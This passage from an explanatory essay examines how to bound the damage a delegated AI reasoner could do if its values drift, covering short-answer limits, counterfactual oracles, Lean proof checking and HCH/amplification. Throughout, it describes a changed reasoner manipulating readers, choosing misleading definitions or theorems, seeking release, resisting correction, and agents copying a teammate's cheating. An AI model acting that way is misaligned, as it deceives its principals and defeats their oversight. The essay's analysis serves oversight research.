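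The bound covers only disasters, but a changed reasoner can do a lot of damage without causing one. Suppose that none of the 32 programmes is dangerous but most would each waste $4 million. A hostile reasoner will waste that amount every time the foundation asks. If the foundation asks once a year, it could lose $40 million in ten years without ever acting on an answer its experts would have called unsafe. Shortening the list to the eight programmes the directors already like would reduce the loss, but it would also leave less for the reasoner to decide.

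A short answer also makes a change in values harder to notice. A reasoner that had to write ten pages defending programme 19 might reveal that it no longer cared much about patients. If it returns only the number 19, the directors can't tell whether it compared the benefits carefully or stopped thinking about patients weeks ago.

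## When can a long answer be accepted?

A number from 1 to 32 can't include an explanation, and many of the questions people want to delegate need an answer of many pages. A principal might still accept a long answer if the reasoner gains nothing by misusing it, and the *counterfactual oracle* is an attempt to remove that incentive. A principal might also accept a long answer that a computer can check without relying on the reasoner, such as a formal proof, because the check removes most of the opportunity for misuse.

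### Reward for answers nobody reads

If a principal always shuts an oracle down before reading its answer and gives it no reward, the oracle gains nothing by manipulating its readers, but it also gains nothing by answering well. Armstrong and O'Rourke solve this by hiding a few answers at random.

Suppose the foundation hides one answer in a hundred. Nobody ever reads a hidden answer. A program stores it, waits to see what happens, and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The other 99 times, the foundation gives the oracle no reward, shuts it down, and only then reads what it wrote.

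The oracle can earn reward only for hidden answers, so if it wants reward, it does best to write every answer as if nobody will read it. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) analyses this design with causal diagrams and concludes that whenever the oracle has an incentive to influence the world, it is unable to do so.

Unlike a list of 32 permitted numbers, this protection doesn't depend on the length of the answer. The foundation can ask for forecasts of a thousand outcomes, and the program can add up the scores.

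### Why the honest forecast earns the most

The program needs a scoring method that gives the oracle no incentive to distort its answer. Under a *proper scoring rule*, a forecaster expects the highest score by reporting the expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

Let *F* be the quantity the foundation asks about, such as the number of patients a trial will recruit, and let *o* be the oracle's answer. A common proper scoring rule is the negative squared error, −(*F* − *o*)². If the trial is equally likely to recruit 200 or 400 patients, an answer of 300 always has a squared error of 10,000. An answer of 400 has a squared error of 0 or 40,000 with equal probability, which averages 20,000.

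Now let *H* be the event that the answer stays hidden. The reward is −(*F* − *o*)² if *H* happens and zero otherwise, so

expected reward = −P(*H*) × E[(*F* − *o*)² | *H*],

where E[… | *H*] means the expected value given that nobody reads the answer. Write *m* for E[*F* | *H*], the expected number of patients in that case. The expected squared error then splits into two parts:

E[(*F* − *o*)² | *H*] = Var(*F* | *H*) + (*m* − *o*)².

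The oracle can't change P(*H*), because a random device determines which answers to hide. It can't change the variance or *m* either, because an answer that nobody reads has no effect on the trial. It controls only (*m* − *o*)², which is smallest when *o* = *m*. The best answer is therefore the expected value of *F* given that nobody reads it.

The same argument shows that the score *g*(*o*) + (*F* − *o*)*g*′(*o*) is proper for any smooth, strictly convex function *g* (one whose graph always curves upward). Its expected value is *g*(*o*) + (*m* − *o*)*g*′(*o*), the height at *m* of the tangent to the curve at *o*. The curve lies above each tangent except where they touch, so the oracle again does best with *o* = *m*. If *g* is also increasing, the foundation can ask which outcome is most likely and how likely it is, and the oracle does best by answering both parts honestly.

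### Twenty-six companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the design on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, company number *i* made a profit of 26 − *i*. If people saw it, investors and customers reacted, and the profit became 70% of that figure plus 60% of the prediction. For example, a company that would have made 6 if nobody saw the prediction made 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8 when people saw a prediction of 6.

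The network learned only from cases where its predictions were hidden from people, and its error in those cases fell to zero. It still made errors when people read its predictions and acted on them, because their actions raised profit above the level it had learned to predict.

An oracle rewarded for being right *after* publication would instead forecast 10.5 for the same company, since 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5. That forecast would be accurate only because the oracle published it.

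The experiment confirms that the scoring works as the algebra predicts, but it's weak evidence about manipulation because a network this simple could not have planned to influence anyone.

### What can the program score?

The method works only for questions that the program can later score. If the foundation asks whether a treatment works, it has to test the treatment whenever the answer is hidden. Otherwise the oracle has no reason to answer that question well, even when the directors read the answer.

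A moral question has no outcome to wait for, but the foundation could ask the oracle to predict what people would conclude about it. A reader of *Contest* suggested promising that, if the oracle stayed silent, one would spend a week and then write the most useful possible message to one's past self. The oracle would predict that message. The foundation could promise that a panel will study the 32 proposals for a year if the answer is hidden, and ask the oracle to predict the panel's report. Ninety-nine times in a hundred, the directors would get a long, reasoned report without waiting a year. The panel would have to do the study the other one time in a hundred, so if it costs $2 million, the expected cost is $20,000 per question.

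In the other case, the panel has to actually meet, so the foundation can't ask what people would conclude after a century of reflection. This again limits thinking time, but for the panel rather than the oracle. It also means that any change in the panel's values is about as large as what happens to people who spend a year on a committee.

The program would also have to compare two long texts, which is much riskier than comparing two numbers. A reader proposed measuring the texts' similarity with a machine-learning model, but noted that the oracle might write text that exploits the model's weaknesses. The oracle may also need many hidden answers to learn from. A foundation that asks one question a year and hides one answer in a hundred would wait about a century for the first hidden answer, so it would have to train the oracle on other questions beforehand.

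Another danger is that an accurate forecast can carry a message from someone other than the panel. If a hostile AI would take power during the year in which the oracle stayed silent, it might write the panel's report, and the oracle would predict what it wrote. If people used a chain of oracles to relay messages from further ahead, an AI decades in the future could influence the present in this way. The proposed remedy was to stop using oracles for the length of the forecast after every hidden answer, and to insure against the cost. This breaks the chain but doesn't rule out a single hostile report.

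### Asking again

Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking another copy of the oracle when the first answer is hidden. The foundation will be tempted to do this, but the original oracle could anticipate it. The directors would read the second copy's answer 99 times out of 100, so the original would forecast a world in which people had read an oracle's answer. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's terms, the directors want the expected value given that both answers stay hidden, but they get the expected value given that only one does.

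The foundation can promise not to ask again, but it can't promise that other funders won't ask. If ten other funders ask their own oracles about the same trials and hide their answers at different times, every oracle learns from a world shaped by the other oracles' published answers. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) therefore adds the condition that the imagined world contains no other AI predictors, or that people ignore all of them. The funders could achieve something similar by sharing one random draw, but only if they all agreed to go without advice at the same time.

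*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a version where answers are hidden only in the model the oracle uses for planning, so the foundation would never have to go without an answer. But actually hiding some answers also keeps the oracle's forecasts accurate, and without those cases the foundation depends more on the oracle's model being right.

### A reasoner that wants more than this reward

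For a principal worried about value change, the design's main weakness is that it requires the oracle to care only about its reward for the current answer. Otherwise the oracle could use the answers people read to arrange easier questions for its successors, or to get itself released. The low-bandwidth oracle has the same weakness.

One reply is that training need not encourage such behaviour. *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* describes the design as an ordinary kind of machine learning in which developers pick the training cases at random, after the system has answered. They never train the system on an answer that someone has read, so training can't reward it for influencing readers.

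That is a good reply to the worry that training will teach manipulation, but it doesn't help if the reasoner acquires a new goal while thinking. A reasoner that has come to care about the role of AI in medicine may give up a 1% chance of reward to send the directors 300 persuasive pages. *Conditioning Predictive Models* adds that the incentive could also return if the reasoner cares about more than one episode, or if it uses a decision theory that takes account of what similar agents will do. The paper still regards the design as significant progress.

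A short list fails more gently, because it still restricts a changed reasoner, whereas the counterfactual oracle's answer has no limit on its length.

### Forecasts for a world that no longer exists

Even an honest counterfactual answer may be the wrong one to act on. Its premise is that nobody reads it, and Heitzig (2026) points out in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* that anyone who does read it knows this premise is false.

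This matters less for warnings. If the foundation asks what will go wrong with programme 7, it wants to know what would happen if nobody acted on the warning, so that it can act. But a founder who asks how likely her company is to succeed wants to know her chances after she and her investors have heard the answer. In Heitzig's example, a forecast of 10%, 80% or 90% would come true if the oracle announced it, so the oracle would set the company's chance of success by choosing which one to announce.

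Heitzig's solution is for the oracle to report a range of probabilities, chosen by a rule that people fix in advance. Suppose the company has a 40% chance if the oracle says nothing, and repeated announcements and reactions would push that down to 10%. In the simplest version of the rule, the oracle reports "10% to 40%". This version assumes that a higher forecast never lowers the company's chances, and that people react to a range no more extremely than they would to some single figure within it. A more even-handed version covers every self-fulfilling forecast, but its range here is "10% to 90%", which is too wide to be of much use.

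Bengio and colleagues deal with the same problem by separating the system that predicts from the one that releases answers. Their predictor estimates what would follow from each possible announcement. If several announcements would come true, separate code chooses among them using written criteria that people can audit. The reasoner no longer makes the choice, but the directors still have to set the criteria.

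### Proofs that nobody has to read

If a program can check the whole answer, the principal does not need to assume anything about the reasoner's goals. The clearest examples are in mathematics. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes Lean as a programming language and proof assistant for writing exact definitions, statements and proofs. A small program called the *kernel* must accept a proof before Lean counts it as correct.

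AI systems now write very long proofs of this kind. In September 2026, dozens of Anthropic's Claude agents produced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, the proof has 13 million lines and uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who had been leading a human effort to do the same, compiled it himself. His own machine ran out of memory, so he needed one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He ran the code in a sandbox because unfamiliar code could in theory delete his files.

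If the principal wrote the statement, the principal receives only one bit from all 13 million lines, which is whether the kernel accepts the proof. The laboratory described earlier, which asked whether its AI system was safe, also received one bit, but the reasoner could falsely answer "yes". If the kernel is sound, a hostile reasoner can't get a false statement accepted, and the worst it can do is fail to supply a proof.

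The kernel has to be sound. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), reports in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that in July 2026 a false result got past both the official kernel and an older version of an independent checker, because each had a bug. His team fixed the kernel within an hour of the bug report. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes four additional kernels that now come with Lean, so people can check a proof with several independent programs. One of them, con-leche, has been proved never to accept a contradiction, assuming that a standard form of set theory is consistent.

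In November 2026, Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Breitner, who created con-leche with AI help, recalls in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that people used it when they rushed to check the proof. Breitner had not seen any AI agent exploit a kernel bug unless someone had asked it to.

### Does the statement say what people meant?

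Lean's kernel checks that a proof establishes a statement, but people have to check that the statement is the one they wanted. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right and is false. The theorem says that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. The two-line version fails because it allows any natural numbers, which in Lean include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

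This mistake is harmless because nobody can prove the false version. Accidentally making a statement too easy would be worse, because the kernel would then accept a proof of something that hardly matters.

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an AI system, about 45% of them with Lean code. Xena counts 290 theorems with code, and for about 38 of these the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper offers a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary, so Lean has not confirmed the conjecture. OpenAI never said the code covered every main result, but someone who saw only the words "comes with Lean code" could easily have assumed it did.

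Long definitions make the comparison harder. Also in October, the company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's writer had not met anyone who had carefully checked all the difficult ones. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof works, since a wrong list probably could not have been proved complete. That evidence is reassuring when the prover is trying to prove the real theorem, but much less so when a reasoner with changed values writes both the definitions and the proof, because it can choose definitions that make its preferred conclusion true.

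The foundation would face this problem as soon as it asked for anything involving values. It could ask for a proof that one way of dividing its money benefits patients more than any other. The checker could confirm the arithmetic, but someone would first have to define "benefit" exactly, which is the judgement the directors wanted to delegate. If the reasoner writes the definition in 5,600 lines, one line that gives too little weight to pain could change the result, and the proof would still be valid.

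### What comes with the proof

A formal proof usually comes with a paper that explains the idea and why the result matters, and suggests what to do next. The kernel checks only the proof, so its verdict doesn't cover these parts of the paper.

The written version of a proof may differ from the one the kernel checked. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that the company fully formulated its results in Lean. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares the two versions and finds that the Lean proof does not follow the written one. The Lean proof still establishes the theorem it states, but a reader who learns the method from the written proof is relying on an argument that no machine has checked.

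Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can always translate mathematical prose faithfully, because resolving its ambiguities is harder than the halting problem (deciding whether any given program will ever stop). This result concerns the worst case, and an expert can still compare a particular paper with its code. But the expert then has to read the long answer, which the checker was supposed to make unnecessary.

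A principal could have another AI system screen the explanation, but text that passes the screen can still carry unwanted influence. It is safer to delete the explanation and keep only the verdict. The foundation loses little by this if it only needs to know that the software controlling a drug pump can never exceed a certain dose, but much more if its directors hoped to understand something new.

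Checked results can also mislead when the reasoner chooses what to prove. If the foundation lets its reasoner decide which facts about the 32 programmes to prove, a reasoner that favours programme 19 could prove ten true theorems about the strengths of that programme's trial design and none about its weaknesses, and the kernel would accept all ten. The foundation can avoid this by writing the list of statements to prove before the reasoner starts, and by treating a missing proof as a reason to look more closely.

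## Can many short tasks replace one long deliberation?

If an hour of thought is safe but a question needs a month, a principal could divide the question among hundreds of reasoners who each think for an hour. Each would have little time to change, but together they might still do a month's work. Christiano later worked out a version of this idea, after an earlier proposal in which one simulated person thinks until their views settle.

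### A person who can consult copies

Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018) describes a man called Hugh who has a machine that answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine too. Hugh is in effect asking a copy of himself, who can ask further copies, and so on. Christiano named this arrangement HCH and considered it the best way he knew to specify "a human's enlightened judgment" precisely.

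The copies make progress only if they break the questions into smaller ones. If Hugh passes on every question unchanged, so does every copy, and nobody does any work. But suppose he has to prove a theorem and sees that it would follow from three simpler results. He asks for a proof of each. The copy who gets the first result splits it again, and so on until a copy gets a result he can prove directly. Each copy then passes his proof back to the one who asked for it.

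Nobody can build HCH, because it needs an unlimited supply of perfect copies. *Iterated amplification* approximates it through training. In the *amplification* step, a person works with several AI assistants that imitate what people do in a short time, and this team can answer harder questions than the person could alone. In the *distillation* step, developers train a new assistant to give the team's answers directly. The person then works with copies of the new assistant, and the cycle repeats. Short tasks make the training practical, since developers can collect thousands of examples of what people do in ten minutes but not of what they do in ten years.

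### The foundation's question in two levels

Suppose each worker has one hour. The worker at the top is asked which programme to fund, and has 32 copies assess one programme each. The copy assessing programme 7 asks five more copies how many patients it would reach, how much it would help each of them, how sound its statistics are, what it would cost and how likely it is to finish. Those five read the relevant pages and answer. The copy turns their answers into a short report, and the worker at the top compares the 32 reports.

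This takes 1 + 32 + 160 = 193 workers and up to 193 hours of work, but the longest chain of dependent thought is only three hours, one for each level.

How values change determines whether the foundation is safer with 193 workers than with one reasoner who works for 193 hours. The table applies three of the invented patterns from earlier and assumes that the workers' values change independently.

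| Pattern | One reasoner for 193 hours | 193 workers for one hour each |
|---|---|---|
| Steady drift of one unit per hour | Values move 193 units | No worker's values move more than one unit |
| Constant hazard, 1 − exp(−*T*/1,000) | 18% chance of a change | 18% chance that at least one worker changes |
| Falling hazard, 1 − exp(−√(*T*/1,000)) | 36% chance of a change | 99.8% chance that at least one worker changes |

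Splitting works very well against steady drift. Under a constant hazard, it doesn't make a change in values less likely, but it usually makes one less harmful. A single reasoner whose values change in hour 50 does the other 143 hours of work with the new values and then chooses the answer, whereas most of the 193 workers supply only one figure about one programme. Under a falling hazard, splitting increases the risk, because every worker has to go through the first hour, when a change is most likely.

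One wrong figure can still change the ranking. A changed worker could put programme 19 in first place by reporting that it would reach ten times as many patients as it really would.

The hardest judgement also remains undivided, as it did with Drexler's separate services. Copies could summarise patients' accounts or list the arguments on each side, but the worker at the top has less than an hour to weigh years of life against years of pain.

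### Is it the same as thinking for a long time?

Supporters often treat HCH as a stand-in for one person who thinks for a very long time. One supporter gave the example of choosing where to buy a house. With enough time, a person could visit every neighbourhood in hundreds of cities and judge features such as safety and prices. Many clones of that person could do the same if each checked one feature of one neighbourhood and sent the result up.

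This example assumes that the problem splits well, which is the point in dispute. When challenged, supporters said the comparison was an intuition and might be false. They also said the safety plan needs only the weaker claim that a large team of copies of a non-expert could be as capable as an expert.

A commenter on *Humans Consulting HCH* asked how hard a problem such a team could solve if each person had one day and could ask ten questions, with ten levels in all. That makes about 1.1 billion workers. Christiano guessed that they could get from no calculus to general relativity, at least if they could refer to material without reading it, but said most people were less optimistic. The commenter wasn't convinced, arguing that one day isn't enough to become fluent even in calculus. Extra workers don't help with inherently serial problems. A deeper tree allows more steps in sequence, but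 each worker can pass on only as much of their understanding as fits in a message.

For a principal worried about value change, HCH has one advantage over a single long deliberation, because no worker has time to become a fanatic gradually. But the principal may also lose changes they would endorse. The reasoner who began to give pain some weight did so because they had read patients' accounts of it. In HCH, the copy who reads the accounts may be just as moved, but reports only "severe pain on most days", and the worker who makes the decision never sees the accounts.

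HCH can also have more than one solution if the chain of questions never ends. The same commenter imagined a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving that answer to the next person. Every copy would then behave as the definition requires. Christiano accepted that such solutions can exist and said people would have to work to rule them out.

### One bad worker in ten thousand

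Large trees need very reliable workers. If each worker independently has a one-in-10,000 chance of going wrong, the chance that at least one of 10,000 workers does is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63%.

In the tree of 1.1 billion, about 110,000 workers would go wrong.

Redundancy can greatly reduce this risk. Suppose the foundation gives each of the 10,000 tasks to three copies and follows the majority. A task then fails only if at least two copies go wrong, which has a probability of about 3 × (1/10,000)², or three in 100 million. The risk that any of the 10,000 tasks fails is about 0.03%, for three times the work.

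In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano uses the term *reliability amplification* for combining copies of an agent into a group that fails less often than a single copy. He supposes that on one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn, and hopes to combine copies of himself into a group that gives in to such an urge on only one day in a billion. For example, three copies could discuss the question, each propose an action, and then vote for all the proposals they approve of.

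The copies must be able to recognise one another's good answers. Suppose a question has 99 good answers and one bad one, and each copy picks one at random. If the copies can't recognise the good answers they didn't pick, voting can't reduce the error rate below 1%. This is rarely a problem for arithmetic, but two thoughtful people can easily give different answers about the value of a year without pain.

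Through discussion, a changed copy can also change the others. For example, programming agents in Vaid's teams cheated far more often after seeing a teammate's cheat, even when a reviewer had rejected it.

The most serious limitation is that an argument that would persuade one copy to sabotage the group will probably persuade them all. Splitting an answer between copies had the same limitation. Christiano calls such an argument an *attack*, whether or not anyone wrote it with bad intentions.

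### Limiting what each worker reads

Alignment researcher William Saunders distinguishes two kinds of worker in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*. One is the *high-bandwidth overseer*, who has between 15 minutes and a day and can read as much of the material as fits in that time. The foundation's 193 workers are of this kind. If one of them goes wrong, what that worker writes to the others can easily corrupt them too.

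A *low-bandwidth overseer* sees only messages from a fixed, finite set. Both the original question and the answers from other copies must come from this set. A worker can still pass on longer material without reading it. For example, it may ask whether an unread document mentions a control group and get back only "yes" or "no".

This approach limits the messages anyone can send to the reasoner, to make the set of possible messages small enough to check for attacks. The earlier bound on short answers limited what a reasoner could say to the principal.

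Christiano estimated how many questions such a check could cover. One person who writes a test question every 30 seconds, full time, produces about 200,000 a year, so ten people produce two million. He guessed that people who deliberately look for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as people who pick questions at random. It therefore seemed feasible to test whether 100 million (10^8) random questions contain an attack. He felt fairly safe relying on 10^8 questions and fairly unsafe with 10^30, and didn't know where in between the attacks would start.

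Saunders translated these numbers into sizes of message.

| Kind of message | About 10^8 possibilities | About 10^30 possibilities |
|---|---|---|
| Typical English text | 10 words | 38 words |
| Any sequence from a 10,000-word vocabulary | 2 words | 7 words |
| Any string of lowercase letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |
| Greyscale image with 16 shades | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |

Typical English allows more words because it is predictable, so most ten-word sequences never occur. The two limits are about 27 and 100 bits. Ten words are enough for a crude threat, such as "Refuse programme 19 and children will die", but not for a long philosophical argument.

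A lookup table could replace a worker who can receive only 10^8 different messages. As Saunders points out, people could record the response to every possible message in advance. At 30 seconds per entry, about 400 people could fill the table in a year. Anyone who doubts that a vast number of lookup tables could assess a medical programme should therefore also doubt that low-bandwidth overseers could.

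A lookup table would be an almost ideal worker for a principal worried about value change, because it always gives the same response to the same input and no argument can change its entries. Any bad values would have to come from the people who filled in the table or from the way the responses combine.

### Splitting questions until they are safe

The small set protects the group only if workers can break big questions into pieces that fit within the set. *Security amplification* is the hope that a group can be harder to attack than any of its members, because no member has to look at anything complicated enough to contain an attack.

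Christiano defined the complexity of a question *Q* as

*k*(*Q*) = −log *μ*(*Q*),

where *μ*(*Q*) is the probability that a well-meaning person picking questions at random would pick *Q*. With logarithms to base 2, a question with a one-in-a-million chance has a complexity of about 20 bits. Let *k*_A be the complexity of the simplest attack on one worker, and *k*₀ the complexity below which the workers no longer need to split a question. If *k*₀ is smaller than *k*_A, the group can split every question into pieces too simple to be attacks. The simplest attack on the group is then more complex than the simplest attack on a worker. Developers could next build a group out of such groups, and continue until any remaining attack is too complex for anyone to find.

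The argument also needs sub-questions to be simpler than the questions they come from. Christiano supposes that, half of the time, the person picking at random thinks of a question and then picks one of the *N* sub-questions that would come up in answering it. A sub-question's probability is therefore at least the combined probability of all the questions that could lead to it, divided by 2*N*. If *N* is 16, the sub-question is more probable, and so simpler, than its parent as long as the parent accounts for less than 1/32 of that combined probability.

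The question "How reliable is a trial without a control group?" easily passes this test because it could come from hundreds of proposals. But the question of whether one scientist's unusual argument should change the foundation's idea of health could come from only one. That question may be no simpler than its parent question, and it is the sort that could contain an attack. Christiano was sure his definition of complexity was not the right one and hoped for a better one.

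### What happened when people tried it

*Factored cognition* is the idea that people can solve hard problems by breaking them into small pieces that make sense on their own. The research organisation Ought (2020) tested it on 51 film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a whole review and made a claim about it that was very likely true or very likely false, such as that the film takes a progressive view of gender relations. The expert supported the claim with smaller claims, each backed by quotes. Another expert added quotes that counted against them.

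The judges had not read the review. Each saw only one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. The researchers accepted a claim only if every step seemed likely enough. The judges did no better than chance without an argument. With the two-level arguments and the best scoring rule, the method accepted 10 of 24 true claims and 1 of 25 false ones.

The researchers had chosen that rule after seeing the results. They rejected a claim if the lowest estimates for any step fell below 23%. Under a more moderate rule, only 60% of the accepted claims were true. The judges often disagreed widely about the same step, so small changes to the rule made a large difference.

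A strict rule does have an advantage if some workers have changed, because one bad judge can't get a bad programme accepted while the others object. That judge can still block a good programme by giving a step a low score. Many good answers also fail under a strict rule, as 14 of the 24 true claims did.

The judges made some of the mistakes because they couldn't see the whole text. One false claim was that a film's activists were in high school, and the quotes called them "kids" and "brats". Readers of the whole review could tell from details such as one character's college degree that the critic meant immature adults, but these details were scattered, and the opposing expert couldn't fit them into a short quote. For most of the false claims accepted under the moderate rule, the judges didn't notice that some evidence was missing.

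In an earlier experiment by the same organisation, in 2018, programmers solved mathematical puzzles in a relay. Each worked on a puzzle for ten minutes, then passed their notes and code to someone new. One person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. The 103 volunteers spent 48 hours on 40 puzzles and solved four. One chain of 41 people failed, probably because of one wrong line of code that nobody found in their ten minutes. One participant sometimes spent a whole turn reading ten pages of notes, and made the most progress when an earlier participant had left a clear, separate job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

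The players were new to this way of working, and many puzzles got only a few turns, so better methods might have done much more. The relay also differs from HCH in that it passes one growing file from person to person, while HCH gives separate questions to separate people.

Language models have had mixed results with divided work. Liu's puzzle-solving agents learned less when they worked in a chain than one agent did alone, whereas the models Greenblatt used misreported their work less when he gave them smaller tasks. Some subjects divide well. In the AI-written proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, each intermediate theorem has an exact statement, and the checker can confirm it without any information about its purpose. A question like "Does this programme respect patients' dignity?" has no exact statement, and nobody can check part of the answer without knowing what that part is for.

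Iterated amplification also requires each generation to supervise a more capable one. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) models such chains of supervision with Elo ratings, which are used to compare chess players. A 400-point lead in rating means an expected score about ten times the opponent's. In the paper's numerical examples, supervision succeeded less than 52% of the time when the final system was rated 400 points above the first supervisor, even with the best number of steps in between. This suggests that many careful intermediate steps would not by themselves keep the last system under control, although it is not direct evidence about splitting questions.

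### Why offices struggle with this

Companies have always had strong reasons to divide hard problems among people, and critics think their results should discourage anyone who hopes to divide problems without limit. One critic, who had worked at several startups, gave the example of a business owner and a lawyer who draft a contract together. The critic expects an owner who is also an expert in contracts to write a better one, because the owner and the lawyer each fail to ask about things that only the other would recognise as important.

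An engineer made a similar point about design teams. Ten people can design a better device than one, but only because they constantly explain things to each other and come to understand much of the same material. The easiest way to fix a problem with a laser may be to change the software, but nobody will notice this if the laser specialist knows only about lasers. A hundred people with a tenth of the time each would not have this shared understanding.

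Defenders reply that HCH removes much of what goes wrong in offices. Copies of one person don't compete for promotion or hide mistakes to protect their department. They can also learn an elaborate way of working together once and use it everywhere, whereas a company has to teach it to each new employee. In economic theory, many inefficiencies of firms and markets come from people's different interests, which supports part of this argument.

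The critic answered that most people in bureaucracies are trying to help, and that startups of about 20 people with a shared goal still have a lot of trouble coordinating. Even people who trust each other may not know how much their requests burden others. During the pandemic, members of one shared house all trusted one another to be honest but still spent hours each week negotiating rules about infection risk. They saved most of that time by charging one another a fee for the risks each person took.

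Copies with the same values would avoid some of the usual problems, but the engineer's objection would still apply, because it doesn't depend on anyone's values. Proofs and production lines show that some work divides well, but HCH works only if nearly every part of a hard problem divides well, and every part of those parts does too.

### What people know but can't take apart

The researcher Wei Dai proposed translation as a harder example. A good translator may know how a French sentence should sound in English without being able to say why. The translator can use this knowledge only when reading the whole sentence. If each worker sees only two or three words, the group can't use it, however many workers there are.

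Christiano expects translation to get worse and accepts this loss. He says the group may eventually know no French and have to recommend a dictionary. He hopes the group could still become arbitrarily intelligent by learning to use outside sources, including human experts. Its skills would then be in a store of information it had built up, and the workers would need only a small core of general reasoning.

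Christiano also had some encouraging evidence from images, which people normally recognise at a glance. He played three rounds of a game in which two debaters argue over what a picture shows. One might say it is a cat because it has pointy ears, then defend the claim about the ears by describing where two lines meet. The debaters continue until they disagree about a single pixel, which the judge may look at. He thought the honest debater could win quite easily, so a group that saw only pixels should be able to classify the picture.

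Values may be more like translation. The foundation's directors might recognise an undignified treatment when they read a full description of it, but have no definition they could divide into yes-or-no questions. Understanding a request and trying to be helpful also depend on a sense of the whole person who is asking. A group that lacked this sense could ask outside experts for it, but long conversations would expose the experts to the same corrupting arguments, and short ones would leave out the same knowledge.

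Saunders concludes that people would first have to work out how to reason in explicit steps, and that low-bandwidth workers would learn those steps rather than really learn to reason from humans. With high-bandwidth workers, developers can give a difficult philosophical question to someone sensible, but with low-bandwidth workers they have to know beforehand how to do philosophy in pieces of about ten words. This might still be easier than answering the questions, since people can sometimes describe a method for finding an answer they don't know. But directors who don't know how to compare pain with years of life may not know of such a method either.

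### Values that no worker has

Even if every worker keeps the right values, the whole group may not act on them. Yudkowsky's *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* compares HCH to Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following written rules. Yudkowsky adds that if the answers include a restaurant order, the person can't choose food they like, because they don't know they are ordering. Similarly, good people who each handle one step of a calculation can't direct its result toward good ends if none of them understands what the calculation is for.

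He describes workers who know only arithmetic, can learn algebra in a day, and then stop. He doubts that any number of them could invent an advanced method for training neural networks unless they were running some larger program without understanding it. In that case, their good intentions would not affect the program's goals.

Christiano agrees that well-intentioned workers can carry out a badly aimed process. But he thinks bad aims come from particular kinds of optimization, and he hopes to combine workers in ways that avoid those kinds. He suggested settling the disagreement by finding and testing simple tasks on which the two of them would predict different results.

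Two harmless questions can together produce the wrong kind of optimization. A worker asks one copy, "What do the directors want?" and gets a description of their values. The worker then asks another copy, "Which plan is best according to this description?" If the description is slightly wrong, the best-scoring plan may include keeping the directors from correcting it, because a correction would lower the plan's score. This can happen even when the second copy answers its question correctly and neither copy tries to deceive anyone.

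Christiano's suggested wording is closer to "Given my best guess about what the directors want, what should I do?" This lets a worker ask the directors more, or reject a plan that would take control away from them. But good sense alone is not enough, because the worker has to know why the first wording is dangerous. Christiano thinks the general problem of which kinds of optimization to avoid is unsolved.

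Selection among messages can also give the group an aim that nobody chose. Suppose a worker at the bottom of the ten-level tree ignores the question and writes that the person at the top urgently needs to hear about AI in medicine. Most such messages will go no further. But if each worker passes on the most striking of the ten answers they receive, the one that reaches the top is the most striking of a billion. It may be true and important, or it may just be something people are very likely to repeat. This can happen even if no worker thinks for more than a day and all of them sincerely believe the foundation needs to know what they pass on.

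## How do the limits trade off against one another and against usefulness?

When a question can't be split, the principal has to decide how long one reasoner may think about it, based partly on how much damage the answer could do. A small model with invented numbers illustrates this.

### A worked model

Let the value of a fully thought-through answer be 1. After *T* hours of thinking, the foundation's reasoner has achieved 1 − exp(−*T*/10) of that value, which is 63% after ten hours and 95% after thirty. Its hazard rate is 0.001 per hour, and if its values change, it does damage *D*, measured in the same units. The net value of delegating is then

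1 − exp(−*T*/10) − *D*(1 − exp(−0.001*T*)).

The best time to stop is when another hour would add as much expected damage as benefit. Setting the derivative to zero gives

*T* = ln(100/*D*)/0.099.

| Damage *D* | Best thinking time | Benefit | Chance of a change | Expected damage | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47 hours | 0.990 | 4.5% | 0.045 | 0.945 |
| 10 | 23 hours | 0.902 | 2.3% | 0.230 | 0.672 |
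| 100 | Don't delegate | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

After 23 hours, one more hour of thought adds about 0.01 to the benefit. If *D* is 10, it also adds about 0.01 to the expected damage, so the foundation should stop. If a narrower answer reduces *D* to 1, the same hour adds only 0.001 to the expected damage, and it's worth continuing for another day or so. The extra time makes the reasoner about twice as likely to end up with changed values, but the foundation should accept this because the change can do much less harm.

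Each halving of *D* adds seven hours to the best thinking time. The 2^*k* bound implies that removing one bit from the answer halves the most a hostile reasoner can be expected to do, so each bit the foundation gives up could allow roughly seven more hours of thought.

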